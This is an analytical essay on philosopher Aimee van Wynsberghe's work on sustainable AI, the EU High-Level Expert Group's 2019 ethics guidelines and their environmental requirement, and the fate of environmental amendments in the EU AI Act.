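# Aimee van Wynsberghe, the EU expert group on AI and environmental rules for AI

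## The EU expert group and its 2019 ethics guidelines

Aimee van Wynsberghe is a Canadian philosopher of technology who first worked on the ethics of robots. Since 2021 she has argued that the European Union should make companies measure, justify and limit the environmental cost of artificial intelligence. That cost includes the carbon emitted in training AI models and in storing and processing their data. It also includes the minerals, water and land that the hardware uses, as she and the data ethicist Gry Hasselbalch describe in *Artificial Intelligence, Power and Sustainability*. Both women sat on the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a 52-person panel that the European Commission appointed in June 2018. In April 2019 the panel published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, a non-binding text that made environmental well-being one of seven requirements for AI systems.

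Van Wynsberghe began her career working with surgical robots at a Canadian research centre, according to the World Economic Forum's *Aimee van Wynsberghe*, a profile from her time as an associate professor at the Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). She wrote a book on healthcare robots and co-founded the Foundation for Responsible Robotics. She later moved to the University of Bonn on a Humboldt professorship, where she directs the Institute for Science and Ethics and founded the Bonn Sustainable AI Lab. In 2021 she defined sustainable AI as a movement to change the whole lifecycle of AI products for the sake of ecology and social justice. Her interest in nature predates the lab, as the publication list on the University of Bonn's *Prof. Dr. Aimee van Wynsberghe* includes a 2018 article on the ethics of environmental robots.

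### The expert group

The Commission announced a European AI strategy in April 2018 and chose its advisers through an open selection that spring. About 500 candidates applied, and the Commission chose 30 men and 22 women, according to AlgorithmWatch, a civil society organisation that held one of the seats until October 2018. According to TU Delft's announcement, *Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe appointed in new High-Level Expert Group* (2018), the experts were to advise on future AI policy and on the ethical, legal and social questions that AI raises. They were also to steer the European AI Alliance, a forum through which the Commission gathered public views. One working group wrote the ethics guidelines and another the recommendations on policy and investment. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, chaired the expert group. While the discussions were still going on, Sabine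 Köszegi, a member of the group and a labour scientist at the Vienna University of Technology, described them as "intense, difficult and at times emotional" (Köszegi).

The group produced four main documents, starting with the guidelines. In June 2019 it published the Policy and Investment Recommendations, addressed to the EU institutions and the member states. In July 2020 it issued a revised version of the guidelines' checklist, called the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, and a paper applying the group's recommendations to particular sectors. Its mandate ended that month. Some biographies are out of date. The Lamarr Institute, a German AI research centre, lists van Wynsberghe as a current member, alongside the Bonn posts she took up afterwards. The SICT Doctoral School's *Prof. Dr. Aimee van Wynsberghe* correctly says that she "has served as a member", and she and Hasselbalch describe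 their own membership in the past tense.

### How the guidelines work

The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Lawful AI complies with existing law. The experts said little more about this, since they took compliance for granted and did not intend to give legal advice. AI must also be robust, meaning reliable, because a badly built system can do unintended harm. Most of the text concerns the ethical part, and it moves from the abstract to the concrete in three steps.

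At the top stand four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, meaning roughly that people can find out how a system works and why it reached a decision. From these the group derived seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists as:

1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
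3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

Finally, each requirement comes with a set of questions for the people who build or use a system. For example, a company might build a chatbot for a city council to answer residents' questions about housing benefit. The principle of explicability leads to the requirement of transparency, which leads to the concrete question of whether the company has told users that they are talking to a machine.

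From June to December 2019, organisations tested the list of questions and sent back comments through a survey, interviews and the AI Alliance. The 2020 version reflects their comments. The list is entirely a self-assessment, in which the company both asks and answers the questions.

### What the sixth requirement asks for

Societal and environmental well-being covers a system's effects on people's social lives and skills, on society and democracy at large, and on the environment. To address the first of these, the builder of the council's chatbot should consider whether residents might grow attached to it and should make plain that its friendliness is simulated. On the environment, the experts wanted AI to work in the most environmentally friendly way possible. They wanted developers to examine the whole supply chain, including the energy a system uses during training, and to prefer the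 less harmful options.

The 2019 checklist has two questions about environmental impact. The first is whether the developer has set up a way to measure the impact of developing, deploying and using the system, with the type of energy used by the data centres as an example. The second is whether the developer has taken measures to reduce that impact over the system's lifecycle. The 2020 version changed the example to the amount of energy used and the carbon emissions, which is more relevant, but it also put "where possible" in front of the question about measuring.

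Suppose the chatbot company wants to answer yes to both questions. It writes to its cloud provider, learns that the data centre buys renewable electricity, and files the reply, which is a mechanism of sorts, at least under the 2019 wording. It then sets the servers to shut down at night, when few residents ask about housing benefit, which is a measure. The company has not counted the energy another firm used to train the underlying model, and it has published no figure. Both answers would still be yes if the council doubled its use of the chatbot next year and the electricity use doubled too. If the company did far more, such as metering every request and choosing the smallest model that does the job, its claim to meet the requirement would be no stronger.

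The guidelines set no threshold above which an impact is too large, and they provide no unit or method of measurement for comparing two chatbots. They don't require the developer to report the result to an authority or to the public. Neither question is about whether the task deserves the energy. The seventh requirement, accountability, favours audits, especially in critical applications, but a benefits chatbot would be unlikely to be a priority, and nobody is responsible for ordering an audit. A company that ignores the guidelines faces no legal consequence, as Chris Klöver and Alexander Fanta pointed out in *No red lines*, a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org that AlgorithmWatch republished in English.

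In the group's defence, it wanted users to adapt the list to each case, since a system that recommends songs raises different worries from one that recommends medical treatment. The experts had already warned in their draft that trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes". Klöver and Fanta, who were otherwise critical, found the guidelines remarkably concrete compared with earlier codes of conduct. That is fair for the passages on fundamental rights and on explaining decisions, but less so for those on the environment. The environmental passages better fit the legal scholar Stefan Larsson's observation that AI ethics guidelines in general state aspirations but are "often procedurally weak" (Larsson (2021), in *AI in the EU*).

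### Van Wynsberghe's own part

The guidelines are a collective work of the group's 52 members. No source credits van Wynsberghe, a philosopher who later founded a sustainable AI lab, with a particular passage, so the record doesn't show whether she wrote the environmental requirement.

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* for consultation in December 2018. The draft had five principles and ten requirements, but none of the requirements or checklist questions concerned the environment. The environment came up only under the principle "do no harm", where a short paragraph said that environmentally friendly AI "may be considered part" of avoiding harm. A footnote listed the computing power that AI systems need, the warehouses that store their data, and the minerals in their devices' batteries, which often come from uncertified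 mines where people work in inhumane conditions. The final guidelines, completed four months later after more than 500 consultation comments, included the environment among their seven requirements.

The footnote resembles van Wynsberghe's later work, which gives miners and people living beside heaps of electronic waste as much weight as carbon, but the resemblance is weak evidence that she wrote it. The draft credits the concept of environmental friendliness to a 2018 paper by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, another member of the group, and colleagues. When van Wynsberghe and Hasselbalch later described the guidelines, they wrote that the group had developed the requirements, without claiming a share for themselves. They also recall that van Wynsberghe was arguing in 2019 that AI ethics had neglected sustainability. On this evidence, she was one of 52 signatories of a text with a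 modest environmental part, and she was dissatisfied with the field at the time.

### Industry and the red lines

Other members were dissatisfied for other reasons. The best known is Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, who presented his complaints at the European Parliament in March 2019, before the guidelines were published. In his slides, he counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers among them (Metzinger (2019)). He also defined "ethics washing" as cultivating ethical debate to delay, avoid or replace regulation. In an op-ed the following month, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He thought the phrase "trustworthy AI" was confused, since only people can be trustworthy, and an untrustworthy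 company with robust AI will behave badly more efficiently.

Metzinger's main grievance was the loss of the red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draw some up, which they did over several workshops. Klöver and Fanta report that the list included autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. According to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), Ala-Pietilä instructed Metzinger to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and Metzinger said the industry members threatened to leave if the word stayed in. The four items remained as "critical concerns", as they were already called in the December draft, where the group admitted that it had not agreed on how serious they were.

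Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that industry dominated the group. By her count, the software company SAP in effect had three seats: its own, that of the lobby association DigitalEurope, and that of the chair, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Companies and business associations together held 26 seats. EUobserver also counts 26, but out of 56 members, perhaps because it includes people who joined or left along the way. Thiébault Weber of the European Trade Union Confederation told EUobserver that nobody knew what criteria the Commission had used to choose members, and internal documents showed that the Commission had at first planned for more civil society experts and fewer from companies. EUobserver also found that at least nine of the academic and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology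 firms. TU Delft is one of those institutions, but a university's funding is not evidence of how van Wynsberghe herself was funded.

Some replies were stronger than others. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the director of DigitalEurope, called the group "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group". A Commission spokesperson pointed to its mix of disciplines and views and its balance of gender and geography, and said it had few ethicists because it did not work only on ethics. The mandate was indeed broader, but that is an odd defence where the ethics guidelines are concerned. Floridi, whose Oxford lab had received money from Google and Microsoft, said that funders did not influence his work. Andrea Renda, who held a chair that Google paid for at the College of Europe, said that he had acted as an independent member and that Google had never interfered. Outsiders cannot check much of this because the Commission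 refused to release the experts' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data.

Some of the pressure to cut text also came from academics, and companies did not always get their way. A section on long-term risks, such as artificial consciousness or superintelligence, was reduced to a footnote. According to Klöver and Fanta, Floridi and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum had threatened to withdraw if it stayed. When Google's representative proposed pasting part of Google's own principles into the text, the other members refused. Most of what is known about the dispute over the red lines comes from members who lost it, and Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on it. Still, the accounts agree with one another and with the wording of the published texts. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not adopt, publicly shared his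 disappointment (Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). Metzinger was scornful of the guidelines but also called them the best text in the world on their subject.

None of these disputes, as the members described them to the two outlets, was about the environment. While the prohibitions were being softened, the environmental passage grew from a paragraph into a requirement. It may have met little resistance because it set no limit on anyone, but that is a guess. The critics' complaint does explain why the requirement set no limit, since a group that would not call even the scoring of citizens non-negotiable was not going to cap a chatbot's electricity use.

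In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI regulation without waiting for the group's final results. Two months later Metzinger and the Vienna philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, also a member, responded with *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* in Tagesspiegel Background. They complained that the Commission had ignored most of the group's proposals, including one for 720 university chairs in AI ethics, and had used its few ethicists as "a fig leaf", but they praised the White Paper's attention to climate change and resources. A year later, however, when the Commission proposed the law that became the AI Act, it left the sixth requirement out of the binding rules.

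### The 2020 study for the European Parliament

Van Wynsberghe had meanwhile taken up a question the guidelines left open, how to get from principles to policy, in a study for the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA), which advises members of the Parliament on new technologies. The work ran from April 2019, the month the guidelines came out, to June 2020, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence* project page. She addressed the study to public bodies that want to use AI and to the companies that build systems for them, because government owes citizens a high standard of transparency and its actions need democratic legitimacy (European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence* (2020)).

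Her starting point is that AI in public use is a continuing social experiment. Nobody knows beforehand everything a system will do once thousands of people depend on it. An experiment on people needs ethical conditions set before it starts, a statement of what the experimenters do not know, and monitoring for as long as it runs. Mihalis Kritikos, who summarised the study for the Parliament's research service, calls this a precautionary approach adapted to AI (Kritikos (2020), in *Artificial intelligence*). He considers three of the study's many proposals the most applicable: a certificate of "data hygiene", a demonstration that the AI application has clear goals, and an "Accountability Report".

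The report is the organisation's response to an ethical technology assessment, which is carried out before anyone uses a system and examines the ethical problems it may raise. The council, for example, might first write down what its chatbot is for, such as shortening waiting times at the benefits office. Its supplier would obtain the certificate for the data. If the assessment then showed that the chatbot gave worse answers to residents who write poor German or Dutch, the council could decide to send those residents to a human clerk. It would record the problem, the decision and the reasons in its report before the chatbot went live. If a resident later complained of wrong advice, there would be a dated record of what the council knew and what it chose to do.

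This goes further than the guidelines' checklist, where a company can answer yes without recording its reasoning. But a log shows only that somebody made a decision, not that the decision was good. The Parliament's abstract describes logging as only "the first step". According to Kritikos, van Wynsberghe also raised practical doubts about who should carry out the assessment, what exactly the ethicist would do in it, and whether small and medium-sized firms could afford it.

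Neither the abstract nor Kritikos's summary mentions environmental impact. Both focus on transparency, fairness, data and accountability, the main concerns of AI ethics in those years. An assessor could raise the chatbot's electricity use as an ethical problem, and the council would then have to account for it in its report. But the proposals, as the Parliament presented them, don't require the assessor to consider environmental impact.

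## Van Wynsberghe's case for limiting the environmental cost of AI

In January 2021, seven months after the study for the Parliament ended, van Wynsberghe submitted a short opinion paper, *Sustainable AI* (2021), that put the environment at the centre of AI ethics. She divided the field's history into two waves. Philosophers first worried about superintelligence and robot uprisings, and later about biased data, facial recognition and decisions that nobody could explain. She wanted a third wave to address the damage that AI itself does to the environment. To her knowledge, no earlier academic article had tried to define sustainable AI.

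### The argument

Van Wynsberghe distinguishes two branches of sustainable AI. AI for sustainability means using AI to reach environmental or social goals, such as bringing clean energy to more people. The sustainability of AI concerns the environmental impact of making and running AI systems. She thought the second branch had too few researchers and too little funding.

Her first premise is that AI will be as pervasive as the internet or the smartphone. She based this on promises from industry and policymakers that AI would spread across the public and private sectors, and she pointed to systems that already helped doctors with diagnoses, legal officials with judgments and personnel departments with hiring. The second premise is that making and using AI harms the environment, so a technology on this scale needs the same scrutiny as mass farming or the clothing industry. The third is that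 using AI is a choice, and a society doesn't have to develop it for every purpose. She concluded that any discussion of AI for sustainability must also address the sustainability of AI.

Van Wynsberghe is right to count AI's own emissions. Anyone who wants to know whether a system that forecasts solar power helps the climate has to subtract what the system emits. But her stronger claim, that AI for sustainability cannot be achieved unless someone addresses its environmental impact at the same time, doesn't follow. A forecasting system that saves a thousand tonnes of carbon dioxide and emits one tonne does good even if nobody has counted that tonne. Her contrast between training Go-playing programs and the roughly 600 million people who, by her figure, lack modern electricity is also weaker. It is a fair comment on priorities, but cancelling a training run would not supply those people with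 electricity.

### What she asked for

The paper ends with demands on governments and other institutions:

- taskforces on sustainable AI within governments, which would actively seek expert opinion on AI's environmental impact;
- a duty on companies and public institutions to report the carbon emissions of all training and tuning of AI systems;
- funding for small and medium-sized firms that work on making AI itself sustainable, as well as on AI for sustainability;
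- a "proportionality framework" for assessing whether training or tuning a model for a particular task is proportionate to its carbon footprint and general environmental impact.

Van Wynsberghe named the European Commission as one institution that should create the framework, as part of the regulatory options in its 2020 White Paper. She thought the framework was especially important for AI projects that the state uses. She also wanted to require technology companies to use software such as Carbontracker, which predicts a training run's emissions during the run. Carbontracker's users can choose whether to stop a run that exceeds the prediction. Van Wynsberghe wanted to require companies to stop such runs, but she did not say who would set the limit.

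Her definition of sustainable AI covers the whole lifecycle, including use, but the reporting duty covers only training and tuning. Most of the energy probably goes to running finished models, which is called inference. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, cite estimates from the chipmaker NVIDIA and from Amazon that inference makes up 80 to 90% of the work. Many researchers also overlook use. Of the 92 papers on AI's environmental impact that Kudina, van Uffelen and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *The ethics in sustainable AI*, 38 dealt only with training and two only with use.

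### Checking the figures

Van Wynsberghe writes in her introduction that training a single language model can emit about 600,000 lb of carbon dioxide, roughly what five cars emit over their lifetimes. She takes the figure from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019). They multiplied the hardware's power draw by the hours of training, added 58% for cooling and other overheads, and converted the electricity to carbon dioxide at the American average of 0.954 lb per kilowatt-hour. They got 192 lb for one training run of a large Transformer, the type of network on which large language models are built. The 626,155 lb is their estimate for a neural architecture search, in which a program tries thousands of network designs to find a better one. Van Wynsberghe does mention the search when she repeats the figure later in her paper.

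Even for the search, the estimate was far too high. Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, where the search had taken place, published a correction two months after the journal accepted van Wynsberghe's paper. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the program tested every design at full size, but it used a smaller model and smaller batches of data. That error alone made the original estimate of 284 tonnes 18.7 times too high, and the corrected figure for an average American data centre is 15.2 tonnes. With Google's own chips and data centre, the figure falls to 3.2 tonnes, about as much as three passengers emit flying from San Francisco to New York and back. Google had an obvious interest in a low number, but the team set out its calculation step by step, and Strubell made suggestions for the paper.

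Van Wynsberghe misunderstands what Strubell and colleagues meant by tuning. She describes it as re-purposing or refining a model, and writes that they showed it to be more expensive than training the model in the first place. They were counting repeated training with different settings, which naturally costs more than training once. In their case study, they estimated that tuning a model for a new dataset takes 24 training jobs and $118 of electricity, against $5 for a single job. People now mostly use "fine-tuning" for a short round of extra training on a finished model. Patterson and colleagues list fine-tuning among the ways to save energy, because the developer doesn't start from scratch. A rule against tuning could therefore backfire if it led a company to train a new model instead.

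Her broader point about scale has held up better. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 emitted an estimated 552 tonnes, nearly twice the figure she quoted, so her sentence was already true of at least one model when she wrote it, though not for the reason she gave. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-wrote, reports 1,248 tonnes for Google's Gemma family and 11,390 for Meta's Llama 3 family. It also warns that the five-car figure misleads as a measure of AI training in general, since many training runs emit only a few kilograms. The correction by Patterson and colleagues also supports her demand for reports. They blamed the error on the difficulty of reconstructing emissions afterwards, and concluded that developers of large models should measure and publish them.

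### The proportionality test on two cases

Van Wynsberghe applied the test herself when she suggested that policymakers should not permit anyone to tune a deep learning language model for recruiting staff or predicting which employees are about to quit. She wrote that the environmental harm is too great for something so "menial (not to mention ethically problematic)".

She gave no figure for this environmental impact, but her source allows a rough estimate. Suppose the council with the housing-benefit chatbot also wants a model to sort job applications. Training the language model in the case study by Strubell and colleagues emitted 39 lb per run, so 24 runs would emit 936 lb, or about 425 kg. That is less than half of what they count for one passenger's flight between New York and San Francisco. With 5,000 applications a year, the council would emit 85 g for each. The number would be different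 for a current model, and it would grow if the council retuned the model every year, as van Wynsberghe expected users to do. Still, 85 g is a weak ground for a ban. Most of the case for one rests on the words in brackets, because a model that discriminates against older applicants would harm them even if it ran on solar power.

Suppose a weather service trains a network to detect extreme weather in climate simulations, and the training emits ten times as much carbon. Most people would approve, because better knowledge of floods and storms could save lives. Falk and van Wynsberghe (2023), in *Challenging AI for Sustainability*, classify such systems only as "AI towards Sustainability", because a prediction changes nothing until somebody acts on it. Before the German floods of July 2021, which killed 184 people, policymakers knew of the danger, yet about a third of the people in a later survey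 had received no warning. On this view, the network's benefit depends largely on local authorities and warning systems, and a regulator would have to guess at that benefit before the training began.

Van Wynsberghe doesn't say who should do the weighing. An employer will rate its own recruitment tool highly, and a climate ministry may do the same with its simulations. She also doesn't give a scale for comparing kilograms of carbon with a fair hiring decision or a timely flood warning. The result also depends on the alternative. The council could compare its tuned model with clerks who read every application, a simple keyword filter, or a general model that needs no tuning. The footprint also depends on where the model runs. Falk and van Wynsberghe cite a study in which the carbon per kilowatt-hour varied by a factor of 40 between data centres. For the council's 24 runs, that is the difference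 between about 20 kg and 800 kg, so a ban on a type of task would apply equally to runs with very different footprints.

The two also concede that nobody can yet calculate whether the net environmental impact of AI for sustainability is positive, so the framework could not yet work as a calculation. It could still require developers to state what a model is for and why the task justifies the energy, a question the expert group's checklist left out.

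### Measurement before limits

By the summer of 2022, the Commission's proposal for the AI Act was under negotiation. In *Stuck in an Unsustainable Infrastructure* (2022), an interview in AlgorithmWatch's magazine, van Wynsberghe said the proposal was "not doing anything at all really" on sustainability. Her main complaint was that it did not treat ecological risks as risks that require an assessment.

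She had also become more cautious about limits. She could imagine a carbon cap, or a training cap that would allow a developer a certain number of processors for a certain number of hours. But she thought any such cap would be an uneducated guess until there was data on how much electricity training uses and how much water cooling takes. She therefore advocated mandatory measurement and transparency first. This position is more defensible than her earlier proposal to ban tuning models for recruitment, which she made without the data she now considered necessary.

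When the interviewer raised the industry's claim that transparency is difficult, van Wynsberghe said she had often heard that ethics would stifle innovation through "annoying checks and balances procedures". She replied that she wanted good innovation, that AI itself had once seemed infeasible, and that companies should not make it at all if they could not make it sustainably. This explains her priorities but doesn't show that the transparency duties would be easy to meet. For the energy used in training, however, the industry's researchers support her. Patterson and colleagues call the calculation straightforward. It multiplies the hours of training by the number of processors, their average power and the data centre's overhead. Tracing the minerals in a processor back to the mine, which van Wynsberghe also wanted to make compulsory, is much harder, and a small firm that rents its computing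 power could hardly do it. Her 2021 proposal to fund smaller firms might ease the burden, but she meant the money for sustainable innovation rather than paperwork.

### The Bonn lab

Most texts about the Bonn Sustainable AI Lab come from the University of Bonn. The university's *Sustainable AI Lab officially opened* describes the lab as a place for researchers to study the environmental, social and economic costs of AI. In November 2021 the university announced that the lab would bring an artwork to the UN climate conference in Glasgow and that van Wynsberghe would speak there about AI's hidden costs (University of Bonn's *COP26 in Glasgow* (2021)).

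The documented advocacy comes from van Wynsberghe and her co-authors, in signed papers and interviews. No submission to the EU institutions by the lab itself has been found. Her paper with Sophia Falk, who also works at the lab, has the most detailed proposals. Falk and van Wynsberghe want developers to publish an emissions report for each training process, and data centres to publish their energy and water use. They want chip manufacturers to consider certification schemes for the metals and minerals they use. In a footnote, they add that all AI applications should be held accountable for their environmental damage, like other emission-intensive industries.

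### Who bears the cost

Van Wynsberghe's case goes beyond carbon. In their 2025 chapter, Hasselbalch and Van Wynsberghe argue that the people who mine the metals for AI hardware, and those who live beside its waste, have no voice in the debate about AI. They note that the UN's Brundtland report of 1987 had already described how the risks of technology in general are spread across the world while the benefits are concentrated in a few countries. According to the University of Bonn (2023), speakers at the lab's second conference also said that some countries that supply the early stages of production or take the waste may never benefit from AI.

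This makes proportionality harder to establish. When a European employer saves time and a miner in another country falls ill, the gain and the loss belong to different people, and an overall benefit doesn't help the miner. Clean electricity doesn't solve this problem either, because a data centre running on wind power still needs mined metals.

Hasselbalch and van Wynsberghe also warn of lock-in. Once businesses and public services depend on an AI infrastructure, it becomes difficult to replace, even if it turns out to be unsustainable. Some developers already have little choice, such as one in their examples who works in Argentina and depends on the cloud services of Amazon or Microsoft. A reporting duty on such a developer would achieve little unless the cloud company had to supply the data. Lock-in is also a reason not to wait too long for complete measurements before setting limits, which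 is in tension with van Wynsberghe's proposal in the interview to measure first and set limits afterwards.

### Critics of "sustainable AI"

Some critics who share her concern about the environment object to the idea of sustainable AI itself. Schütze (2024), in *The Problem of Sustainable AI*, credits van Wynsberghe with looking past the software to the mines, water and waste behind it, but thinks that the search for good uses of AI continues, now with a call for cleaner methods. Schütze attributes this to a faith in technical solutions that benefits the companies selling them. Schütze argues that using AI to achieve sustainability means relying on a broken system to fix itself, because the industry depends on underpaid data workers and on the extraction of minerals and personal data.

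This is persuasive as a criticism of corporate marketing, but it fits van Wynsberghe less well, since she had insisted in 2021 that using AI is a choice and had said in 2022 that what cannot be made sustainably should not be made. A year before Schütze, Falk and van Wynsberghe had gone further. They called AI inherently unsustainable to date, declined for the time being to call any system "AI for sustainability", and complained of "free riders" who use the label for marketing. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a stricter definition can make the term usable. Schütze grants that AI may provide good climate solutions, such as water management systems, but considers their social and environmental harms too great to ignore.

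Rainer Rehak of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin is more practical. In *On the (im)possibility of sustainable artificial intelligence* (2024) he calls sustainable AI a "change placebo", which lets a society carry on as before. He gives the example of city traffic, which an AI system can optimise only after people have decided whether to favour cars, bicycles, clean air or short journeys, and that decision is the hard part. Rehak overreaches when he says that large language models are used largely for misinformation, surveillance and "desire creation", a claim for which he cites a single blog post.

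However, Rehak's proposals do fill two of the gaps in the proportionality test, which are what alternative to compare AI with and who decides. He would compare an AI system with lighter methods, such as traditional statistics, and rule out AI wherever these give similarly usable results. The council would then have to try the keyword filter first. He wants the decision made by collective negotiation in the public interest, preferably without AI stakeholders. That condition could have excluded up to half the members of the 2018 expert group.

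## Environmental harm as a risk in the AI Act

The AI Act does not require anyone to weigh an AI system's environmental harm against its purpose. A company's duties under the law depend mainly on how people use its system and on the danger this use poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the environment to many of these duties, but negotiators removed most of the additions from the final text.

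### How the law sorts AI systems

The AI Act bans a few uses outright, including some forms of citizen scoring, although the expert group had been unwilling to call such a ban non-negotiable. The next tier, high-risk systems, includes safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. It also includes sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. The provider, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, must manage the risks, document the system and check it against the requirements before selling it. For a third tier, which includes chatbots and image generators, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Few duties apply to most other systems.

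Suppose the council that wanted help with its job applications buys a small classifier that ranks applicants and runs on an office computer. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the classifier is high-risk even if it uses very little electricity. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that public authorities must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it.

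Suppose a company trains a large image generator on thousands of processors, and its customers make a million pictures a day. Warso and Shrishak (2024) point out in *Hope* that image generation is among the most energy-intensive uses of AI. Yet the company's main duty for the generator is to mark the pictures as artificial. The generator's legal position can depend on what the pictures show, but not on how much electricity it uses. For example, under amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026, generators have been banned since 2 December if they readily make sexual images of real people without their consent and lack adequate safeguards.

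Sorting AI systems by use works well for discrimination. Software that ranks songs may be almost identical to software that ranks job applicants, but only the second can keep somebody from getting a job. Sorting by use works badly for carbon emissions, because a kilowatt-hour from the same power station does the same damage whatever it powers. Gailhofer, Führ and Gröger (2023) write in *The European Parliament's amendments to the AI Act* that environmental harm often comes from seemingly harmless applications used on a large scale, and that it rarely has an obvious victim who could complain. They suggest requiring commercial AI applications above a certain size, for example a continuous power demand of 10 kilowatts, to disclose their environmental impact. The image generator would be far above that threshold and the classifier far below it.

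When the Commission decides whether a general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk", it may consider the estimated energy used in training. Warso and Shrishak count this among the law's environmental provisions, but energy serves here as a measure of computing power, and so of what the model might be able to do.

### Parliament's attempt to add the environment

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 left AI's environmental footprint to voluntary codes of conduct. Its one binding environmental rule required providers of high-risk systems to report incidents that seriously damage the environment. A year earlier, the Commission had said in its White Paper that the environmental impact of AI needed attention throughout the lifecycle and the supply chain. Nikolett Aszódi recalled this in AlgorithmWatch's *The EU's AI Act* (2022), a position paper in the magazine that also carried van Wynsberghe's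 criticism of the draft. AlgorithmWatch wanted environmental risk to become a criterion for classifying systems as high-risk, and wanted organisations to monitor and disclose the resources their AI consumes.

The European Parliament's environment committee gave its opinion on the AI Act in 2022. Its rapporteur, Susana Solís Pérez, presented the Act as part of the EU's effort to reach its environmental and climate objectives. Margrete Auken, a Danish Green member, went further, proposing to put sustainability "at the core" of the European AI framework, according to Parltrack's *68 Amendments of Margrete AUKEN related to 2021/0106(COD)*. The full Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* file.

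Parliament's text turned the sixth requirement of the 2019 guidelines into a principle for all AI systems. High-risk systems would have had to log their energy consumption and make their use of other resources possible to measure or calculate. Organisations would have had to assess a high-risk system's foreseeable effects on the environment before using it. Providers of foundation models, roughly what the final law calls general-purpose AI models, would have had to reduce their energy use and waste.

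One amendment came close to van Wynsberghe's proportionality framework. According to Gailhofer and colleagues, it would have let authorities treat a system as a risk if its environmental effects were disproportionate to its purpose, and ultimately order its withdrawal from the market. Unlike her framework, it would have applied after a company had built the system, and it specified who would weigh the effects against the purpose. No source shows that she influenced this or any other clause. Gailhofer and colleagues cite a 2022 paper on lock-in that she wrote with Scott Robbins, but their brief appeared three months after the vote.

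Gailhofer and colleagues identified a serious weakness in the amendments at the time. Parliament attached most of the new duties to high-risk systems but hardly changed the list of what counts as high-risk. The council would have had to log the electricity its small classifier used, while a large system for planning advertising campaigns might have been exempt unless a duty applied to its foundation model. Environmental danger could itself have made a system high-risk only in critical infrastructure, such as water and energy supply. Gailhofer and colleagues wanted to add AI that controls hazardous industrial plants and water facilities. They suspected that Parliament had held back because it didn't want to look hostile to innovation. Still, they considered the measurement duties feasible, since cloud companies already gave their customers figures on energy and emissions, and they urged the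 negotiators to adopt as many of the amendments as possible.

### What survived the negotiations

Parliament, the Council of member states and the Commission then negotiated the final text in a trilogue. Parliament approved the result in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The table shows what became of Parliament's main environmental amendments in the published law.

| Parliament's amendment (article in its 2023 text) | Outcome | Place in the final law |
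|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection as an aim of the law (1) | Kept, as one of the rights in the EU Charter | Article 1(1) |
| Environmental well-being as a principle for all AI systems (4a) | Weakened to a recital | Recital 27 |
| Environmental danger as a ground for calling critical infrastructure systems high-risk (6) | Dropped | Article 6 has no such ground |
| Power to add high-risk uses because of environmental harm (7) | Dropped | Article 7 covers health, safety and fundamental rights |
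| Environmental risks in risk management, instructions and human oversight (9, 13, 14) | Dropped | Articles 9, 13 and 14 omit them |
| Energy logging for high-risk systems (12) | Dropped, with a request for technical standards instead | Article 40(2) |
| Environmental effects in the impact assessment (29a) | Dropped | Article 27 omits them |
| Less energy use and waste by foundation models, with measurement (28b) | Weakened to documentation of energy use | Article 53 and Annex XI |
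| Duty on member states to promote environmentally beneficial AI research (54a) | Weakened to encouragement | Recital 142 |
| Action against systems with disproportionate environmental effects (65) | Dropped | Article 79 covers health, safety and fundamental rights |

The aim in Article 1 has some legal value, because courts interpret a law's duties in light of its aims. The article lists environmental protection among the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, and the high-risk rules protect fundamental rights. Under Recital 48, anyone assessing how severe a harm is should consider the right to a high level of environmental protection. A lawyer could therefore argue that a very large footprint endangers a fundamental right. That argument would not make the image generator high-risk, because the Commission can add new uses to Annex III only within the areas already on the list.

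Recital 27 repeats the expert group's seven requirements. It says that people should develop and use AI systems "in a sustainable and environmentally friendly manner", nearly the same wording as Parliament's Article 4a in the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A recital explains a law and can guide a court, but it creates no duty of its own, so the environmental requirement in the 2019 guidelines remained largely voluntary under the AI Act.

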